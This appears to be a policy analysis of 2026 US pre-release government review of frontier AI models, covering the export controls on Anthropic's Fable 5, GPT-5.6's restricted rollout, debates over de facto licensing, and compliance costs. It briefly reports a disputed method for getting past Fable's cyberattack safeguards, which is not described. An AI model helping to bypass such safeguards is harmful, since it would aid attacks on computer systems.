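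The larger difficulty is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Someone who asks Fable a question never sees the model's weights or source code, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because people can also reconstruct source code from finished software, with effort, and the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished software.

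Rozenshtein was more generous, calling the legal framework "at least facially plausible". But he wrote the day before the letter became public and had to guess at its contents. No court has settled the question. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, and Anthropic complied under protest.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The information had come from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. David Sacks described the problem as grave. Anthropic called the findings minor and said that models already on the market could produce the same results. It later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company's account of the testers'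 views deserves some caution, but it is hard to reconcile with a reckless launch.

Accounts of what happened before the letter bear more directly on whether a company can refuse. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. An unnamed official similarly told Axios, in remarks quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's statement on the day of the letter did not mention such a request. The same official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defenses. Repairing Fable's safeguards wouldn't have met that condition, which sounds more like a demand to delay the release.

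The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

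Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff to work beside the testers, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that he had lifted the restrictions after it agreed to several steps, including proactively detecting security risks. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so much of this extended what it already did. But it expanded this voluntary work while negotiating the return of its main product, so it is hard to regard the new commitments as entirely free choices.

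### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company expected that it might have to stagger the release. But according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it did not expect to be limited to around 20 partners at launch, with the government approving each customer.

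The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke with Altman on 24 June, and a source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* relays a stronger claim, that Washington cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. Both accounts depend on unnamed sources.

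On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners. Altman wrote publicly that this replaced the open launch planned for that day. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government requested the limited preview and that OpenAI does not want such a process to become the "long-term default". The company complained that the process kept its best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the restriction as a short-term step because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

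It is unclear how much control the government had over the customer list. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The company described a weaker role for the government, in which OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The two arrangements may differ little in practice if OpenAI dropped every name that officials disliked, but there is no public record of officials objecting to a name.

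OpenAI also said it chose a phased release partly because tests can't capture every way people might use a model, even though it found that GPT-5.6 stayed below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its internal safety policy. The company might therefore have been somewhat cautious anyway, but Altman's remark about the planned open launch suggests that it would not have limited access to vetted customers.

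CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company the "green light", and that night OpenAI announced a public launch. The broad release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

A White House official rejected the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

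### The argument for de facto licensing

The most complete statement of the opposite view is the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning think tank, wrote both this article and a later one on Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so the two represent one person's view. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that several together did.

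Conner first argues that the government now sets the standards models must meet, chooses who gets early access, and determines when companies may release a model to the public. The claim about early access has good support, because the order provides for choosing partners jointly and officials helped choose them for GPT-5.6. The claim about standards is weaker, since the published text doesn't require a covered model to pass anything. The order leaves release dates to the company, so for that claim Conner has to rely on what happened to OpenAI.

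His argument also depends on the government being able to punish a company that goes ahead anyway. Commerce had no licensing statute for AI models, yet its letter to Anthropic got a model withdrawn worldwide within hours. Doubts about the letter's legality are of limited help to a developer, because a court may take longer to rule than the restriction lasts. In the supply chain cases, Anthropic waited nearly six months for the California ruling and almost seven for the one in Washington. Courts can sometimes grant temporary relief sooner, but judges tend to be cautious when the government cites national security.

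Litigation might eventually weaken this premise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes someone, apparently Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, urging people outside the AI companies to find out whether they can sue. The person quoted expects the courts to decide the issue ultimately, and thinks the First Amendment should matter a lot when the product is a language model.

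Another claim is that other developers took the letter to Anthropic as a warning. Fear of an export letter probably played some part in OpenAI's decision to accept the government's request, though nobody at OpenAI has said so publicly. OpenAI accepted two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. Conner is "certain" that OpenAI had noticed, and it surely had, but that doesn't establish why it agreed. According to Axios, the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. It may have agreed to maintain good relations or to gain a say in the rules then under discussion.

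The argument rests on incentives as well as threats. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a newsletter article, points out that the order's own incentives push companies to take part, such as the government's role in choosing partners and the secret threshold. The article also considers whether the framework could instead become irrelevant because nothing forces anyone to use it.

Conner concludes that the program is "voluntary" in name only. Others had reached similar views in June. Roytburg and Nolan report that Ball described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for AI companies whenever someone reports a flaw.

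Most of these critics object more to the lack of rules than to government power as such. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and has a basis in law. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. The lack of rules also adds to the burden on companies, since under a formal licensing law a developer would at least know what to submit and whom it could challenge in court.

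### What the two cases prove

Neither company refused a pre-release review. Anthropic took part in one, and CEPA notes that the American and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch. If the officials' account is right, Anthropic got into trouble because it turned down a specific request after the model's release. Its earlier cooperation didn't protect it, which is worrying for any developer that hopes to gain certainty by volunteering for review. But the case is poor evidence of what would happen to a developer that didn't send its model to the testers.

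Lutnick wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). This is weaker evidence for Conner's side than it looks. It seems to contradict the White House's denial that it approves releases, but Fable was under a license requirement at the time, so the government's approval was necessary for foreign users. GPT-5.6 was under no such requirement, so the White House is right about the law for that model. The evidence of an approval in practice comes from anonymous sources, Altman's memo and OpenAI's conduct. Together they are fairly persuasive, since OpenAI openly disliked the restriction and waited for officials anyway.

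Some evidence suggests the threat is narrower than critics fear. Digital Today, citing The Information, reported in June that the White House had no plan to extend the export controls to other AI companies. An official tied the controls to Anthropic's refusal to fix the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though Anthropic said the model could do what Fable had done in the disputed demonstration. Officials may reserve the power for unusual cases, or they may use it against a company they already dislike. Just Security noted at the time that the reason for singling out Anthropic was unclear. If dislike is the reason, other developers can take some comfort, but only while they remain on good terms with the administration.

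None of these accounts includes a developer that declined and suffered no consequences, which would greatly help the White House's case. The lack of an example is weaker evidence of coercion than it seems, because reviews are confidential and a quiet refusal might never become public. Both cases also date from before the August framework, when officials were improvising. A settled procedure could make officials either less likely to use emergency powers or more confident about insisting on a delay.

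A company whose model is well below the frontier can probably decline as freely as the order makes it appear. For the few developers with models in the class of Mythos, the arrangement in the summer of 2026 was already close to de facto licensing if they wanted to launch broadly over the explicit objection of senior officials. Such a developer might doubt that the government would send another export letter, or that the letter would survive in court, and still decide to cooperate. A review can overlap with work the developer has to do before launch anyway, while a letter after launch can take a product away from customers who are already using it.

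## The industry argument that the process is onerous

The argument that pre-release review is too onerous for companies had its biggest effect before any review under the June 2026 order had begun. On 21 May Trump refused to sign an earlier draft after people in the industry objected, and the version he signed twelve days later cut the longest period of government access from 90 days to 30. But two of the companies with the most capable models have since asked for mandatory testing, so it's hard to speak of one industry position.

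### The draft that Trump refused to sign

The White House reportedly shared the draft with companies late on Tuesday 19 May, two days before the planned signing. SiliconANGLE (2026) said it called on developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes milder wording from the draft, under which developers could give the government access "for a period of up to 90 days" before other trusted partners. In that wording, 90 days was the upper limit of a voluntary period, as 30 days is now. Some in the industry reportedly wanted 14 days.

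Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, xAI chief executive Elon Musk and David Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", that Sacks "hated" the draft too, and that it was "just something doomers wanted". (Doomers is a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.) Lennett attributes the last quotation to Sacks, but Axios attributes it to the source. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) credits both Sacks and Zuckerberg with a key role in the lobbying. Musk denied pressing Trump, writing that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign it, according to PYMNTS.

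Trump cited the U.S. lead over China, telling reporters, "I didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead." He did not estimate what the draft would cost a company. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports the closest thing to a business argument. According to people familiar with the discussions, AI companies and Sacks had warned that a 90-day window would be too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. A tech industry source told Axios that the Treasury had no obvious expertise in finding security flaws, and that 90 days of government access might prevent a company from sharing its model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests.

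Some in the industry didn't want the order abandoned. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI supported the May draft. WIRED reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told officials they couldn't put off an order forever, because the models kept getting more powerful. Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross revived the order over the following days, and Trump approved the new version once he felt enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

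Accounts differ on how much else changed. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* describes a significantly weaker document, while WIRED found few substantive changes apart from the shorter period. Lennett's comparison of the texts supports WIRED's account. According to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the clause ruling out mandatory licensing. But Lennett found that clause in the May draft as well, so if they won it, they probably did so before the signing collapsed. The Treasury kept its role. The industry's main gain in those twelve days was a 60-day reduction in the period.

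### Delay

Sacks has publicly made the claim about delay, but he has also partly backed away from it. According to CyberScoop, he wrote on X that the change from 90 days to 30 was "a game changer" because AI developers could now comply without delaying their releases.

That is true only if the review window fits within the final testing a developer would do anyway. The order makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it.

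The case against 90 days was much stronger. Few developers would choose to keep a nearly finished model from their partners for three months. Dario Amodei, whose company favors strict testing, says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could therefore lose its whole lead. If its rivals had to wait as long, the companies would stay in the same order, but all their customers would get the models later.

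OpenAI proposes a different remedy for delay in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper dated the day of the signing. The law would set a deadline for every government evaluation, and if the evaluators missed it because they lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would move the risk of a slow agency from the company to the public. It could also put a limit on the open-ended first step of the current process.

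### Staff, weights and trade secrets

The complaint that review ties up scarce staff is hard to attribute to anyone by name, and seems to be part of the general charge that review is "burdensome". The argument is that the engineers who can explain a new model to government testers are often the same people who have to finish it, and a company can't hire more of them at short notice. OpenAI had to keep technical experts in Washington while officials tested GPT-5.6.

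The best reply is that the leading developers were already doing much of this work under their agreements with CAISI. Some would also accept much more. A framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, work regularly with an independent evaluator and certify each year that they follow their own safety rules. A company that thought staff time was the main obstacle would be unlikely to propose that. This reply is weaker for a developer that has never worked with CAISI and has no team to do this work.

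Companies that want testing also fear leaks, so the fear can't be dismissed as an excuse for avoiding scrutiny. Anthropic's framework treats model weights as a prime target for foreign states and would require evaluators to protect any model that could be misused, including versions with the safeguards removed. It would also bar evaluators from copying or keeping confidential information such as a model's architecture, size or cost.

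They also think the government can manage the risk. OpenAI's paper asks that CAISI get access to classified computing environments where it can evaluate frontier models, which suggests the company could accept tests on secure government machines. Under the June order, a developer still has to negotiate its own terms. That is probably a nuisance for a company with good lawyers and a long relationship with the agencies, but it could lead others to stay out.

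### Secret criteria and official discretion

Companies can't easily plan for a test whose passing mark and procedure are secret. When the order came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that many questions remained about access to models and sharing them with partners. The August framework presumably answers some of those questions for the companies that officials briefed.

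Dean Ball argues that a civilian agency should do most of the testing in the open, because classified testing could easily turn into a permit system. Outsiders could hardly tell whether a secret test had become a condition for release, as they can with a published one. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Ball's comment in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

Defenders of the process can answer that a developer may ask early whether its model is covered, and that secrecy keeps the test questions useful. Sacks's assurance on X that routine upgrades fall outside the order is a weaker answer, because it is based on discussions he took part in and not on the order's text. A company can't safely schedule a launch around it. OpenAI wants the law to define when a new version of an evaluated model needs another evaluation, which would settle this point.

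Others worry about how officials will use the information and access they get. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told CyberScoop that he would watch for attempts to pressure companies into changing their products or terms of service for partisan ends. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, supports testing but warned that the order must not become a way to punish companies for political reasons. Within the industry, Amodei shares this concern and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

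The industry has some reason for concern. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a "war of influence" among presidential advisers and business leaders over a model that went offline, apparently Anthropic's Fable 5. CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on the outcome. If technical results matter so little, a developer may prepare carefully for a review and still find that the decision depends on who has influence with the president.

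This is a serious objection to how officials have behaved, but a weaker one to reviews themselves. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export-control law, and it would keep those powers even if the June order were revoked. Clearer rules would protect companies more than fewer reviews would. Anthropic suggests requiring an agency to go to court before imposing a penalty, to act only on a fixed list of violations, and to hold equally capable models to the same standard. It also suggests letting developers challenge the agency's decisions through a fast judicial review. All of this would need an act of Congress, which many opponents of the current process don't want.

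### From voluntary to mandatory

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls the order part of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". According to Lennett, Thierer worries that such open-ended orders give officials more ways to control AI over time, perhaps including what models may output. On this view, the precedent matters more than the present burden of a review.

Negotiations over the order give his fear some support. According to Axios' source, some participants wanted to make the framework mandatory, and Sacks had to secure its voluntary status. Mowshowitz, who likes the idea of testing much more than Thierer does, similarly argues that if a test result is alarming enough, the national security agencies will act whether or not anyone has authorized them to, and the big developers will infer what the agencies want and comply.

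The terms have so far moved in both directions. They became easier for companies between May and June because the companies lobbied for it. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Because the program is criticized as both too onerous and too weak, it could tighten or fade away. GPT-5.6 shows that officials can ask for more than the order provides without changing its text.

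Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, reportedly thinks that a regulatory regime would strangle the industry's growth and be obsolete as soon as it was created. His work to revive the June order is consistent with that view if he regards voluntary engagement as the alternative to regulation. A leading official behind the process therefore appears to share much of the industry's view of mandates.

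His point about obsolescence is the stronger part of the argument. Amodei himself writes that in 2023 and 2024 there was a high risk of passing laws that imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. The 10^26 threshold in Biden's order was based on the size of a training run, which can become a poor guide to danger as training methods improve. A capability test is easier to keep current, and under the June order officials are to maintain their benchmark as well as develop it.

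Binding rules are harder to update than a voluntary program. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of the OpenAI paper of the same title, Khan (2026) points out that an agency can't rewrite binding rules at will. It normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. That process is slow, but it lets companies plan and makes it harder for the best-connected firm to shape the rules. A voluntary program can change in a week, which helps the officials who run it but has both advantages and drawbacks for everyone else.

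### Rivals abroad and open-weight models

Trump canceled the May signing on the grounds that review would help China. Semafor describes the same fear among accelerationists (people who want AI to develop as fast as possible), including officials at the National Economic Council and members of the vice president's staff. The argument holds only if a later release in the United States narrows the American lead.

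Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 30-day wait came entirely out of that lead, it would use up a twelfth to a sixth of it, and a 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half. But a company can keep developing its next model during the review, so delaying a launch by a month doesn't delay its research by a month. The reported limits on staff use of a model under review could change this. A later release also gives foreign rivals less time to copy the model by training on its answers.

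Amodei's main answer is to slow the rivals instead of exempting American companies. His latest proposals would stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end remote access from China to data centers, and act against the copying of models, according to *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom. WIRED reports that, with the June order signed, Bessent could begin exploring a similar framework with China. Neither approach helps a company whose review starts next month, but both show that the China argument concerns more than the length of the review window.

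Press reports say the August framework exempts open-weight models, so a company that sells access to a closed model could be waiting for a review while a competitor released an equally strong open model immediately. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), thinks that most open models don't compete at the frontier. Customers choose them for their cost, their speed or the control they offer, so few would switch to one because a frontier model came out a month late.

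Lehane also expects open models to approach today's frontier. When one does, the unequal treatment will become harder to defend, but companies would then have a better argument for ending the exemption than for ending the reviews. Lehane warns against turning frontier safety policy into "open-weights policy by another name", which suggests that OpenAI isn't eager to argue for ending the exemption.

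### Small developers

Fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. Paying for lawyers, a secure testing version and people with security clearances may ruin a small firm, even if a large one would barely notice the expense. This is true of most regulation, and it would be a strong objection if the reviews applied to ordinary startups.

There is little sign that any small developer has a covered frontier model. The models that reporters have described as having Mythos-class hacking skills came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, and none of the likely candidates is small. The government doesn't publish which models are covered, so outsiders can't rule out an exception. But a small developer would have had to build a model that matches the hacking ability of models from companies that spend billions of dollars on research.

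The most plausible exception is a startup that takes an open-weight model and trains it further for cyber work. Its costs would be far lower, and the order has no exemption for small companies. If the startup kept its version closed, the reported exemption for open weights might not apply either. It might need to ask whether it was covered, and it would have no government contacts to ask. There are few such firms today, if any, but the number could grow as open models improve.

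Most of the cost to small developers therefore lies in the future. Khan compares evaluation to a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches when it tries to enter the frontier tier. She was writing about the mandatory system that OpenAI proposes, but the comparison also applies to a voluntary process that nobody dares to skip. The cost depends on where the threshold lies and who pays for the tests, and neither is public.

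### Companies that ask for mandatory testing

OpenAI's June paper goes further than the order on one point but does much less on others. Under its proposal, Congress would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would recommend fixes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain what it did about them.

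Companies would also remain free to share a model with outside testers before or during the government's evaluation, whereas under the June order the government comes first. OpenAI prefers CAISI to the NSA, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) still calls the order "another important step forward", and the company said that week that it would comply, according to Dent's *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release* (2026).

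A mandatory review of this kind could well be less onerous for OpenAI than the voluntary one. It would have a deadline, a known evaluator and no veto, and in return federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. Khan is skeptical that it would constrain anyone much. If CAISI is too small to finish on time, developers can release their models anyway, so the strength of the requirement depends on the agency's budget.

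Anthropic asked for more eight days later. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to airplanes and proposes an arrangement like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify an aircraft design before it can carry passengers. A government agency or an authorized private organization would test each large model for four dangers:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
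- loss of control over AI systems;
- automated research that speeds up the other three.

Under the proposal, the government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Two days after the proposal came out, the Commerce Department's letter forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and none of the proposed safeguards applied.

By September OpenAI was also asking for binding rules. Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. A few days later, Sam Altman wrote that developers should slow down when safety work needs time to catch up, and that this would be "well worth this cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. He still sees a difference between the two companies. In an October interview reported in The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying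 Proclamation*, he called his approach "lighter-touch" and said society should accept some bad outcomes, though not catastrophic ones, in exchange for AI's benefits.

Grande (2026) reported that on 30 November both men separately renewed their calls for tighter guardrails. In a new essay, Amodei called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organizations they license, and for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story.

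The essay also proposes a waiting period similar to the one the industry rejected in May. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build future ones. This would restrict a company's own research without necessarily postponing a release, so the burden is different and could easily be heavier. It is difficult to treat 90 days as unbearable in itself when the head of a leading developer proposes the wait for his own company too.

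Altman's post that day was less specific about the law. "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people," he wrote, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In the accompanying essay, OpenAI argues that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds. It presents this as a principle for shared industry standards, and it is unclear whether a government would enforce them. Lehane's September article is better evidence of OpenAI's position on a legal mandate.

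OpenAI supports shared standards partly because they would keep more cautious developers from falling behind, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't. If every company has to meet the same requirement, much of that loss goes away, although the cost of the review work remains. This is probably the main reason companies can complain about a voluntary review and ask for a compulsory one without contradicting themselves.

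### Whether such rules protect incumbents

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the reaction of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, to Amodei's November essay. Le Pogam argues that rules suited to companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and keep new competitors out. He also objects that Amodei worries at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who would hold the kill switch.

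Amodei's defenders, such as Ojha in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, say that he made these arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept making them after Anthropic took the lead. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024) quotes him telling a government summit in November 2024 that "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory". His record is a little less consistent than Ojha suggests, because in 2025 Anthropic campaigned for disclosure laws rather than mandatory testing. Amodei says this reflected his judgment of what the evidence could then support.

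A rule can keep out newcomers whatever its author intended, and Anthropic was already one of the few leading developers in 2024. Which companies the rule covers and who pays matter more than his sincerity.

Anthropic's framework would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup would be large by most standards before the framework applied to it. This exemption means a smaller company could release a dangerous model without any mandatory test, and Anthropic says that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. It also suggests funding evaluators with public money or a common industry fund, which could lower costs for newcomers if the large companies paid most of it.

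Lehane answers the charge by arguing that the frontier developers already largely set their own rules, so public standards with independent checks would reduce their power. That is a fair reply to the claim that big companies would gain control they don't have now, but it doesn't show that a new competitor could afford to comply. Le Pogam's complaint about unchecked officials is less fair to Amodei's earlier work, because the June proposals include court enforcement and limits on discretion.

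The incumbency objection is stronger against the existing process than against these proposals. From a published law with a size threshold, a newcomer can learn when it will have to comply and with what. It can learn neither from the August framework, which is secret, though a few large companies have had a preview. This would greatly help an incumbent that wanted to keep rivals out, but there's no evidence that any of them asked for the secrecy.

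### Which claims data can test

We can test the claim that reviews cause delays by comparing release dates. If reviews slow companies down, developers should take longer to publicly release covered models than they took with similar models before June 2026. The comparison has to account for delays that companies chose themselves and for models that a few partners received long before the public.

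Researchers can roughly test the claim about staff by measuring hours and spending. Companies don't publish what a review costs them, but official estimates for similar duties give a range, and dividing those estimates by a developer's revenue shows how the burden changes with company size. Studies of other regulated industries can show whether fixed costs keep small firms out. The gap between American and Chinese models is also measurable, but so many things affect it that nobody is likely to isolate the effect of a 30-day window.

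The other claims are harder to check. A theft of model weights from a government tester would be rare, and the agencies might keep it quiet. Proving favoritism would require finding two similar models that officials treated differently, which is close to impossible while reviews are confidential. Whether secret criteria make planning impossible depends largely on a text most developers haven't seen. The fear that voluntary terms will harden is a forecast, so the best available evidence is what officials ask of the next few developers with a covered model.

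## What compliance costs in staff, testing and paperwork

Neither the government nor any developer appears to have published a measured cost of a federal review. The available figures are estimates for other duties. Most predate the June order, and some are little better than educated guesses. They are still fairly consistent, at most a couple of million dollars per model for companies that spend hundreds of millions to train one. None includes the cost of keeping a model secure during a classified test, so the total could be several times higher.

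### What a review adds to ordinary testing

A developer under review has to give the testers secure access, provide staff to support them, agree on legal and security terms, and respond to what they find. Only work the developer wouldn't have done anyway counts as a burden of the review.

Developers would do most of their own testing even without government review. In 2023 the leading developers promised the Biden White House that they would test the safety and security of their systems before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the June order's voluntary framework as a continuation of that approach. The big developers also have their own safety policies, which commit them to measuring dangerous capabilities and building safeguards.

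The cost of giving the government access depends on where the model runs. If reviewers log in to the company's own computers, the company mostly has to provide accounts and reserved computing capacity, which developers that work with CAISI already do. Putting the weights in a government facility would cost more, because engineers would have to transfer them securely and get the model running on unfamiliar machines, and nearly all of that work would be in addition to what developers already do.

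Support staff are only partly an extra expense, because the engineers already work for the company. But somebody also has to coordinate the security, legal and product teams with several agencies. Goryachev (2026), a commentator, writes in the blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that this work "has no job title yet". The legal work is almost entirely extra the first time, but a company can probably reuse most of the terms for its next model.

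Responding to the testers' findings is the hardest cost to classify. If testers find a way around a safeguard and the company would have wanted to fix it, the repair isn't a cost of the review, and the company has had some expert testing for free. But if officials insist on a fix that the company considers unnecessary, the review has created extra work, and the fix may make the product less useful to customers. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5, for example, blocked more harmless requests.

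The more testing a developer already does, the less a government review adds to its costs. A company with no safety policy would pay much more, though some of that money would go to testing it arguably should have been doing already.

### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

The only official federal estimate for a similar duty comes from a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have carried out the reporting section of Biden's order, which Trump rescinded four months later.

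Under the proposal, a company would email the department every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The department would send back questions about the company's training work, security and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to finish an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

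The department estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, but didn't explain how it arrived at the number or convert it into dollars. It thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", so the average per company is uncertain. It would be about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one person's time, if there were 15 companies, and 1,000 hours if there were five.

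The department had some experience to draw on, because it had sent companies a mandatory survey on the same subjects in January 2024. But the estimate covers only paperwork. The rule would have made companies report the results of any tests they ran, but it would not have required them to run tests or give officials access to their models. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the cost of government testing, though it is reasonable for the cost of reporting.

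The technology policy think tank ITIF objected in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that reporting could disproportionately burden open-source projects, which often have no clear owner. This was a minor problem because, according to the department, all or virtually all models in use fell below the reporting threshold. ITIF also wanted reporting to depend on a model's performance instead of its computing power. The June order does roughly that, which probably makes the first step more expensive because someone has to run tests.

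### Estimates for state laws

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The overlap should save companies money, since they can presumably adapt their California documents for the other two states.

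Official analyses of such bills mainly concern the public budget. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53, for instance, lists a potentially significant cost to the Labor Commissioner for enforcing the whistleblower rules, but this doesn't help estimate what a developer pays.

SB 53 should cost developers less than SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the earlier bill would have required annual independent audits and, before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 53 focuses on obligations at deployment and gives companies 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours. A California State Assembly committee had called even SB 1047 "not onerous", partly because it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. That reasoning addresses whether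 developers could afford to comply but leaves open how much compliance would have cost.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used an unusual method, asking several leading language models to read the bill for New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

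Rinehart's figures are estimates rather than measurements, and he takes their wide range as a sign of how uncertain the costs are. In earlier work he compared official estimates for three AI bills with estimates from language models, which tended to be higher for continuing costs. He concluded that officials may be too optimistic, but that comparison only checks one set of guesses against another. His figures are most useful as a hint that the costs are modest, because he opposes the bill and had no reason to look for a low number, yet his estimate was about one full-time employee.

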